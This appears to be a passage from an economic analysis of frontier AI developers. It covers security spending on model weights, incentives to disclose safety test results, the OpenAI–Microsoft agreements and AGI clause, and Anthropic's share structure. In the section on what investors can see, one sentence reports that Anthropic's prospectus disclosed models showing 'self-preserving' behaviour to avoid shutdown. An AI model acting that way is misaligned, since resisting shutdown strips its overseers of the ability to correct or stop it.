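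### When funders need the developer

Hart's coal example also suggests a reply to the critics. A plant owner who fears hold-up can build midway between several mines. Transport costs more, but no single mine owner can then dictate terms. Anthropic has done something similar by spreading its compute contracts over several suppliers. If one of them demanded an early release, Anthropic could move some work to the others, though not quickly or cheaply.

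Suppliers also come to depend on a large customer. Broadcom supplies Anthropic and guarantees its chip debt, so it would hurt itself by cutting Anthropic off. Microsoft also needed OpenAI in 2023, and Microsoft's share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke. But that dependence gave Microsoft a reason to intervene.

Revenue can also give a founder more freedom. Suppose the company in the worked example has grown and would earn 70 even if it delayed the release. The investor would recover the 60 whatever the founder chose, so the founder could keep full control without a grant. With enough revenue, she could pay for the next project without an investor.

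But revenue gives her this freedom only while it exceeds the company's bills. If the company owed its suppliers 60 whether or not it released the model, and earned only 50 by delaying, it would be 10 short even if investors had no say. Most of Anthropic's compute commitments likewise don't shrink if it sells less.

The reply is therefore stronger against the fear that one funder will give orders than against the fear that a developer can't afford to stop earning. A developer that used up its cash during a delay would have to go back to investors, who could then set conditions, as OpenAI's did. After its share sales, Anthropic could pay for a delay of several months without asking anyone. But that money won't cover its commitments to 2030, so its later freedom to delay will depend on what it earns in the meantime.

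## The case that firms protect too little and conceal too much

A developer funded by its earnings has to decide how much of them to spend on guarding its models, and how much to tell outsiders about what those models can do. Some people who have worked at frontier developers think the companies do too little of both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in his 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that a spy could learn the leading labs' methods by going to a party in San Francisco. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published that June by thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, says that these companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and can't all be relied on to share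 what they know.

A company that counts only its own gains and losses can protect too little and conceal too much at the same time. It stops paying for security once another dollar spent would save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save other people much more. It also keeps quiet about a weakness whenever publishing would hurt it more than silence, even if the public needs to know.

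### How much security a firm will pay for

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The company estimates what a breach would cost it, how likely an attack is, and how likely the attack is to succeed. Spending on security makes success less likely, but each dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum reduces the chance to zero. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the same model, explains that the company does best by spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar in expected losses.

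Here is an example with illustrative numbers. A developer spends z million dollars on security, and the chance that someone steals its model is

0.4 × e^(−z/100).

With no spending the chance is 40%, and every $69 million halves it. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, its spending plus its expected loss, in millions of dollars, comes to

z + 2,000 × 0.4 × e^(−z/100) = z + 800e^(−z/100).

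This total is lowest when 8e^(−z/100) = 1, so z = 100 × ln 8, or about 208. The developer spends $208 million and accepts a 5% chance of theft. Spending another $69 million would cut the chance to 2.5% but save the developer only $50 million.

Now suppose that the theft would also do $18 billion of harm to other people. Economists call this an external cost because the firm deciding how much to spend on protection doesn't bear it. With a total loss of $20 billion, the right amount to spend is about $438 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 0.5%. The additional $230 million saves other people an expected $810 million but saves the developer only $90 million, leaving it $140 million worse off.

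Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad classes of breach function, one of which includes this example, a firm should never spend more on security than about 37% of its expected loss, though other functions can justify half or more. The developer in the example spends 26% of its expected loss of $800 million. To take account of everyone's losses, it would have to spend 55% of that $800 million, so a developer that treated 37% as its limit would spend too little. Gordon and Loeb warned that they did not intend the model for national or public assets, or for potentially catastrophic losses.

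### What a theft would cost other people

Theft of the weights does little harm outside the firm if a competitor uses them to sell a cheap copy, since customers may even gain from the lower price. It does much more harm if criminals use the model to attack hospitals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, points out that thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the developer's country could lose years of technological advantage if a rival state stole the weights.

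Nobody can estimate these costs from experience, because as of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. But the right spending is not very sensitive to the exact figure, since each doubling of the total loss adds only $69 million. If the external cost were $2 billion rather than $18 billion, the right spending would still be $277 million, a third more than the developer would choose for itself.

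### Security slows a company down

Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the main drawback of security is lost speed. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the model, and if teams can't discuss their methods with each other, research may slow down. He thought that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival.

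If each dollar a developer spends on security also costs it a dollar in lost lead over its rivals, it stops spending at about $139 million, when the last dollar saves it two dollars. The chance of theft is then 10%.

| What the decision takes into account | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own loss | $208 million | 5% |
| Its own loss and its lost lead | $139 million | 10% |
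| Its own loss and the external cost | $438 million | 0.5% |
| All three | $369 million | 1% |

The last row probably gives the lost lead too much weight. When one developer falls behind, another usually gains, so the public loses little unless the one that gains is more careless or works for a hostile state. Even so, the developer would choose to spend far less on protection than it should.

If all the leading companies adopted a measure together, none would lose ground to the others. But a company that moves first has to trust the rest to follow. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, pointed out that the companies' safety policies all left room to abandon their plans for stronger security.

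Brundage also proposes making security cheaper by having governments and companies share the cost of research. Suppose this made each dollar twice as effective, so that $35 million would halve the chance of theft. Leaving the lost lead aside, the developer would cut its spending from $208 million to $139 million, but the chance of theft would still fall from 5% to 2.5%, so a small security budget is poor evidence of weak security.

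The incentive problem may be worst where the attacker is strongest. Gordon and Loeb found that it can make financial sense for a company to leave very vulnerable information almost unprotected, because protecting it costs too much for what it achieves. Suppose defending against a determined state is ten times as expensive as in the example, so halving the risk takes $693 million. The developer's first dollar would save it only 80 cents, so it would spend nothing on such a defence. With the external cost included, the first dollar saves $8, and the right amount to spend is about $2.1 billion. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security staff, similarly argues that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research and massive investment, which companies have too little incentive to pay for without government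 involvement.

People who want more security disagree about what it should cover. Aschenbrenner thought training methods needed strong protection years before weights did, because the labs were already discovering the methods that would matter most. Brundage suspects most of those methods would be too expensive to protect, since an employee can pass one on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to guard because they take up terabytes and almost nobody, even inside the company, needs direct access to them.

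### Why silence should give a firm away

Some economic theory suggests concealment should not be a major problem. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may not lie, but can be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, they conclude it is empty. So the seller does best to print the true number, even when it is low.

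The same reasoning applies to developers that have tested their safeguards. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors and customers value a company by its score. If no company published its score, investors and customers would assume a score of 50, so every company above 50 would publish. The rest would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the very worst had anything to gain from silence. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a customer, and noted that a regulated firm tries to persuade its regulator in much the same way.

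Outsiders must be able to check what a company publishes, notice what it leaves out, and know that it has the missing information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a developer may never have run a particular test. A company with bad results can pretend that it never ran the test. One that expects bad results has a reason not to run it, which is worse because then nobody learns about the problem.

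The company must also lose something by staying silent. Investors can pay less for its shares, and a regulator with the power to refuse a licence could assume the worst until it saw the results. But a patient in a hospital that hackers attack with a stolen model would never have been the developer's customer, and has no way to penalize it for staying silent.

### When disclosure helps rivals

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors learn from it. Suppose that publishing costs a company 10, in the same units as its score, and that companies below some score T stay silent. Outsiders value a silent company at the average of that group, T/2. A company with a score of exactly T gets the same from silence as from publishing, so

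T/2 = T − 10,

and T is 20. If publishing costs 30 instead, T rises to 60, and outsiders value silent companies at 30. A company that scores 55 would gladly publish if it were free, but it would be left with only 25 after the cost. It therefore stays silent, and so does a company that scores 5. Outsiders can't tell commercial caution from bad news.

Outsiders also don't know how much disclosure would cost each company. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adds this uncertainty to the theory. Suppose publishing would cost half of the companies 30 and the other half nothing, and outsiders can't tell which are which. By the same method, outsiders value a silent company at about 21. Companies with secrets to protect stay silent if they score below 51, and those without secrets stay silent if they score below 21. A company that scores 15 and has nothing to protect can therefore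 stay silent, because outsiders can't distinguish it from companies that have secrets. If they knew that publishing would cost it nothing, it would have to publish.

An AI company may have an incentive to call its safety information a trade secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that these claims can shield conduct that harms the public, and that the benefits of disclosure may outweigh its drawbacks even when the claims have merit. William Saunders, who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, separates two kinds of confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets could help another organisation replicate a system, while other confidential information, such as internal discussions and some details of safety systems, offers no competitive advantage. Publishing a training method may well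 harm a company's competitive position, but disclosing that a safeguard failed a test would usually give competitors far less to use.

Disclosure could still embarrass the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models that developers use inside their own companies, says that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. But this embarrassment comes from the bad news itself, so it is not a cost in Verrecchia's sense. If outsiders assumed the worst about silence, staying silent would be at least as embarrassing. The risk of helping attackers is a better reason to withhold details. Developers can sometimes avoid revealing too much by publishing a summary, for example that they use a model to write code, without describing how.

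Bertomeu and colleagues show that if silence might conceal an extreme loss, outsiders may value silent companies so poorly that even companies with bad news prefer to publish it, despite the cost of disclosure. This may not lead AI companies to disclose a potentially disastrous flaw, because investors mark down a silent company only for losses they expect to bear. If a disaster would fall mainly on the public, it could be ten times larger without further lowering the silent company's valuation.

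### What investors can see

A developer that needs money can't keep everything from its funders. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a paradox in the sale of information. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Suppose a developer has found a training method that would halve its costs, and wants to raise $5 billion to use it. Explaining the method in public would let competitors copy it, but if the developer explains nothing, investors have to trust its claim.

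A company can compromise by explaining its method privately to investors who promise not to pass it on. Funders can then learn what the company hides from everyone else, as cloud partners with access to developers' finances did. Private disclosure is also risky, particularly when the funder is a competitor. Arrow noted that the law can only partly protect information, because using information tends to reveal some of it, and staff take what they know from one firm to another.

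The paradox is a better excuse for hiding methods than for hiding risks. A developer can publish safety test results and still reveal its training method only in a private meeting, so it gives away nothing it hopes to sell.

Securities law sometimes lets the public read what a company tells its investors. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that some models had shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid being shut down, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But this law exists to protect investors, so a company may be able to leave out a danger to the public that would not affect the value of its shares.

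Outside auditors could also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they examine developers' safety and security practices to assure the people who would benefit from the systems or suffer from their failures. An auditor can look at confidential details and publish only a conclusion, so competitors learn much less. If auditing cut the cost of disclosure from 30 to 10, only developers that scored below 20 would stay silent, rather than all those below 60. Auditing would work only if outsiders trusted the auditor, and they may not if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

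### Reputation, liability and insurance

Each example so far has treated the company's decision as a one-time deal. A company that hopes to keep its customers for years has more to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, discuss reputations and brand names as private ways to make firms keep promises that no court or other outside party enforces. A developer that expects $10 billion in future sales from its present customers would be foolish to risk those sales to save $50 million on security.

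But customers can punish only the failures they find out about, so a company that can hide its failures has less reason to prevent them. Brundage points out that hackers might break into a company without the public ever hearing of it, harming users and national security but not the company's finances or reputation. In the security example, if half of all thefts stayed secret and cost the developer nothing, it would spend $139 million on security rather than $208 million, and the chance of theft would double to 10%.

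Repeated dealing also makes silence easier to notice. If a company published test results with its last five models but releases the sixth without them, outsiders will ask why. This helps meet one condition for Milgrom's result, which is that outsiders can tell when a company is withholding something.

Business customers can pay for some kinds of safety in advance. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to competing firms, which bear the cost when the model gives bad advice or produces toxic text. These firms will pay more for a safer model, so the developer gains from making it safer even if the developer isn't liable for accidents. But the two sides bargain over the price, and the developer may invest too little because its customers keep part of the gain. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. It also covers errors rather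 than theft, but underinvestment is probably worse for theft, since many of those who benefit from better protection don't buy anything from the developer.

Liability could make the developer take account of these people. If courts made it pay a third of the $18 billion in external costs, it would spend about $347 million, and the chance of theft would fall to 1.25%. So even partial liability would close most of the gap in spending. But making the developer pay would be hard, because victims would have to show that someone used the stolen model to harm them. That could be almost impossible if a foreign intelligence service had used it quietly.

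Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to be careful. Arrow observed that fire insurance gives an owner less reason to prevent fires. If an insurer covered half of the developer's loss from theft without inspecting its defences, the developer would again spend only $139 million. Coinsurance, which leaves part of the loss with the insured, limits this effect without removing it. An insurer could limit it further by checking the defences regularly and charging less when they improved. If it also covered the developer's liability to other people, the premium would put a price on the external cost before anyone was hurt.

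The largest losses may be uninsurable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the company to insure, according to International Business Times. Gordon and Loeb left catastrophic losses out of their model because a firm facing one would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. That may be true of founders who have spent their careers building one company. But Arrow noted that shareholders can reduce their risk by holding small stakes in many companies, and the most they can lose on any one of them is what they paid for its shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion might cause either $100 billion or $1 trillion of damage, and would have to pay for all of it. Either disaster would make its shares worthless, so as owners of that company, shareholders have no financial reason to pay extra to prevent the larger one.

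## Whether investors gained control: OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft has funded OpenAI since 2019, and the two companies have rewritten their agreement several times. These revisions are the longest record of what an investor in a frontier developer asks for and gets.

### From donors to investors

OpenAI began without investors. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) set the goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and argued that having no financial obligations would help. Musk gave $38 million in the early years. In early 2018 he proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, refused. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI,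 Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reports that Musk, the largest initial donor, then left the board and reduced his commitment. OpenAI would soon need far more money than he had been giving.

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money but would remain under the control of the nonprofit's board. Returns for the first investors were capped at 100 times their investment, and everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.

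Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It said it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. It built a product the next year. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft's stake was significant but not a majority, and that OpenAI could refuse to license anything if that went against its mission. Microsoft also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not used.

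Microsoft was in a weak position as an investor because it had bought a limited share of profits that OpenAI might never make, and OpenAI's directors had no duty to make them. It was stronger as a supplier because OpenAI had agreed to depend on its computers.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI expected AGI to be worth far more than any earlier technology and worried about what it could do in the wrong hands, so it wanted to decide how to use AGI without owing a commercial partner access. For example, OpenAI might have trained a model that could do most office jobs and judged that releasing it would be reckless. If the model counted as AGI, Microsoft would have had no right to use or sell it, however much it had invested.

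The nonprofit's six directors would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, according to VentureBeat. In November 2023 three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to giving a board this power. But he thought the arrangement could lead to a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because that mission could conflict directly with Microsoft's interest in profit.

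Microsoft had good reasons to want the clause removed. Suppose a licence would earn it $10 billion a year for six years, but each year there is a 20% chance that OpenAI's board declares AGI before that year's money arrives. Microsoft could then expect about $29.5 billion rather than $60 billion, and it would lose the licence just as the technology became most valuable. By declaring AGI, the board would also free its own company from its obligations. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

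The clause hurt OpenAI too, because it discouraged the investors OpenAI needed. Data Center Dynamics put the cost of one of the data centres OpenAI wanted at $100 billion or more, and cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop the clause so that Microsoft could invest further. Altman told a conference in December 2024 that OpenAI "would have picked a different structure" if it had known at the start that it would become a product company and need so much capital.

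By then the clause may already have stopped serving its original purpose. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits to which the earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. A dangerous model with poor commercial prospects would not have counted. Microsoft would have lost its rights only once OpenAI had the means to pay it in full, which is a reasonable way to end a financial arrangement but has little to do with whether a system is safe to release.

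### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The three outside directors needed a fourth vote, and Sutskever provided it. Microsoft had no vote. Yet within days most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him.

The directors had the legal power to do what they did, and no investor could overrule them. But much of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, whom the board could not force to stay. Employees who moved to Microsoft might even have continued the same work, since Microsoft had its own copies of much of the technology.

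If the directors had held out and most of the staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept full control of a company that could no longer do much. The researchers would have worked for Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. By giving way, the directors at least kept the researchers in a company that the nonprofit formally controlled. Someone who cared only about the mission could reasonably have made the same choice.

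Employees also stood to lose from a long fight, which could have ruined a planned sale of existing shares at a reported valuation of up to $90 billion.

Microsoft's offer would have achieved little if the staff had supported the board. If the board had explained itself well enough to keep half the researchers, it might have survived. The episode is therefore good evidence that a funder with compute can decide a dispute between a board and its employees, but weaker evidence that a funder can give orders to a board the employees support.

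Of the six people who were directors at the time, only Altman and D'Angelo are on the nonprofit's board now, according to OpenAI.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In September 2024 the press reported that Altman was planning to take control away from the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Either could have blocked the restructuring, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. Investors could reclaim a reported $26.6 billion, plus interest, but OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would keep control.

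The investors did get rid of the profit cap. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of them, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft's stake, which had been 32.5% before recent funding rounds diluted it, was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had invested.

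Without the cap, the nonprofit would receive much less from an enormous success. Suppose that investors could have taken at most $100 billion in total under the old structure, and that OpenAI eventually distributes the following profits:

| Total profit | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | nothing | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
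| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The real limit was probably higher than $100 billion, because later investors had caps of their own. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference. But in 2019 OpenAI said it expected, if it succeeded, to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. By that forecast, the nonprofit's old claim was worth more than the one it received in exchange, though it was riskier.

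The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on the same day also weakened the AGI clause. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies did not disclose who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. More importantly, Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if they qualified as AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". A finding of AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

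OpenAI had therefore given up the clause's main purpose, which was to keep AGI out of a commercial licence. In the same agreement, it gained the right to release some open-weight models and to develop products with other companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's compute business before any other supplier. But OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

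### Amazon's investment and the end of exclusivity

The loss of that right cleared the way for a deal with Amazon. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion. According to securities filings reported by GeekWire, Amazon may invest the remaining $35 billion at any time, and must do so if OpenAI goes public or reaches a milestone redacted in the filings. The commitment expires at the end of 2028, or sooner if the two companies end their collaboration agreement, which they have not published.

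Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that the redacted milestone could be AGI. Altman seemed to deny this when he said that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". But his statement doesn't rule out a deal that pays out when OpenAI reaches AGI. Such a deal would give the company a reason to declare AGI early.

The other trigger is closer to being met. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. That filing alone has not obliged Amazon to act, because Amazon's deadline under this trigger can't fall earlier than five business days after OpenAI makes the filing public.

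Amazon also gains a large customer. OpenAI had already agreed to spend $38 billion on Amazon's cloud, and then added another $100 billion over eight years. If Amazon invests the full $50 billion, it can expect almost three times as much in cloud revenue. At the price of that funding round, its $50 billion would buy about 6% of OpenAI.

On the day of Amazon's announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own terms had not changed. Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and OpenAI (2026) specified that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were the same as before. This arrangement lasted two months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon might breach their contract. Altman reportedly negotiated new terms with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's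 chief executive. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action.

OpenAI (2026) published the main points of the amended agreement on 27 April. This is how they compare with the earlier terms:

| | July 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | pre-AGI technology only | models and products to 2032, exclusive until AGI | models and products to 2032, not exclusive |
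| Cloud | Microsoft only | other suppliers allowed, but Microsoft keeps exclusive rights to host some services | any supplier, though products normally launch first with Microsoft |
| Microsoft's financial claim | profits up to a cap | about 27% of the shares, and a share of revenue until AGI | its shares, and a share of revenue to 2030 up to a total cap |
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | nonprofit's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | not stated |

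Neither company announced that the AGI clause no longer applied. Willison inferred it from the new wording, under which OpenAI's payments continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley, The Decoder and The Verge (which Willison cites) reached the same conclusion.

They are probably right, except possibly about Microsoft's access to research methods. The phrase applies only to the payments, but Microsoft's licence had covered AGI since October, and Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights that AGI could end. The April announcement does not mention access to research methods. Unless the companies changed that term as well, a finding of AGI before 2030 would still end that access.

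Both companies benefited from the amendment. OpenAI can sell through Microsoft's competitors, and the total it will pay Microsoft is capped. No declaration can stop those payments, and Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI a share, reportedly 20%, of its own sales of OpenAI's models.

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Earlier in the year, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. Microsoft would therefore also suffer badly if it cut OpenAI off.

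### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit could have undone much of this. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, as Ruwitch (2026) reports. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in California, a jury found that he had sued too late. It was an advisory jury, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The deadlines for his three claims had fallen between August 2021 and August 2022, and he filed the case in 2024. Musk said that he would appeal. (His company xAI has taken a separate case against OpenAI, about trade secrets, to the same appeals court.)

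The court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit and had needed a more commercial structure to pay for its work, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Both sides also brought up the founders' early disputes over who would control the organisation.

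Those disputes support OpenAI's account of why it sought investors. If Musk was willing in 2018 to own most of a for-profit subsidiary, he can hardly have thought OpenAI should never have one. But the disputes suggest that the founders wanted control as well as capital. And while the need for billions of dollars explains why OpenAI took investors, it doesn't show that the nonprofit got a fair price when it later gave up the profit cap.

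### Did investors capture OpenAI?

The strongest evidence of investor capture is which promises OpenAI dropped. The profit cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become enormously profitable, and the AGI clause if it had built extraordinarily powerful AI. OpenAI gave up the cap, and most or all of the clause, before either could take effect, while it was seeking capital from investors who disliked them. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman had left by then.

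The evidence against capture is that Microsoft's position has weakened. It began as OpenAI's only cloud provider and later held an exclusive licence, but it has lost both positions. Its stake has also shrunk as other investors have arrived. If it bought none of the shares in the February 2026 round, its 27% would fall to about 23.5% once all the money had come in. Amazon's offer gave OpenAI an alternative, and Microsoft accepted worse terms within two months. Microsoft may also have been less keen to keep its position. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thinks it was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working more with Anthropic.

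Both interpretations are partly right, because investors compete over some terms and agree about others. Amazon's arrival helped OpenAI end Microsoft's exclusive rights, because those rights kept Amazon out. But no investor benefits from a cap on its own profits or a clause that cancels its own licence, so adding more funders would not help OpenAI keep such terms. Raising money from several companies has made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but no better at resisting terms that all its investors want.

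Nonprofit control is the main exception. It continued even though investors had reportedly negotiated the right to reclaim billions if it did, and SoftBank committed another $30 billion in February 2026. Nonprofit control lasted because two attorneys general were scrutinizing the restructuring and had the power to block it. Nobody outside the company had comparable power to insist on the AGI clause.

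### What the nonprofit can still decide

The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. No other shareholder has this right, including Microsoft, whose stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's at the restructuring. The Foundation's safety and security committee oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can stop the release of a model.

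The boards of the Foundation and the company overlap heavily. At the restructuring, all of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, were also to sit on the company's board, and OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. OpenAI's reason for the overlap was to avoid fragmented governance. But the overlap means that most of the people who can overrule the company's directors are also company directors. If they approved a risky release as company directors, they would be unlikely to replace themselves for it as Foundation directors.

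The Foundation can no longer end Microsoft's licence or stop OpenAI's payments by declaring AGI. It would also find a long delay expensive. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has about $750 billion of compute commitments by the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026. That money would cover about eight months of the commitments if they fell evenly over four years, though it may last longer because the bills will probably start lower and rise. But OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, and investors were already worried about its finances.

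OpenAI's staff could also still threaten to leave for Microsoft, which is how they defeated the board in 2023. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, so it could offer unhappy researchers a chance to keep building frontier models. If the Foundation wanted to hold back a profitable model, it would first have to persuade enough of the staff to stay.

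## Whether founders can raise capital and keep control: Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had written most of the company's charter. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic had already created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a growing proportion of its directors. In 2026 the founders added a special share that gives them most of the votes on other matters. Investors still paid $119.5 billion for stock that can't outvote that share.

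### Five classes of share

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in order to list, defines five classes of common stock.

Class A is the stock the public can buy. Each share has one vote, but all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote on general matters, so the founders' single share can outvote them.

Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no votes except where the law requires them. They belong mainly to strategic partners such as Amazon and Google. If a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert into Class A shares, giving the buyer votes that the partner didn't have. Anthropic has also put Class N shares equal to about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund.

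Class F, the founders' share, carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. Its weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new stock, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so the founders keep 50.1% however much the company raises. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. Four votes are normally enough, though some decisions need more. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split for and against in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

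The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That brings their combined voting power to about 61%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would barely affect their control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over Class F.

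Class T is also a single share, held by the trust, which uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on general matters. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Four of the five trustee positions are filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

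Class E stock is for employees other than the founders. It carries votes on only a few matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz reports that employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

### Electing directors

The trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. Because Class F has a majority of the general vote, four founders who agree can fill all three seats. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the board's chair, hold two of these three seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval.

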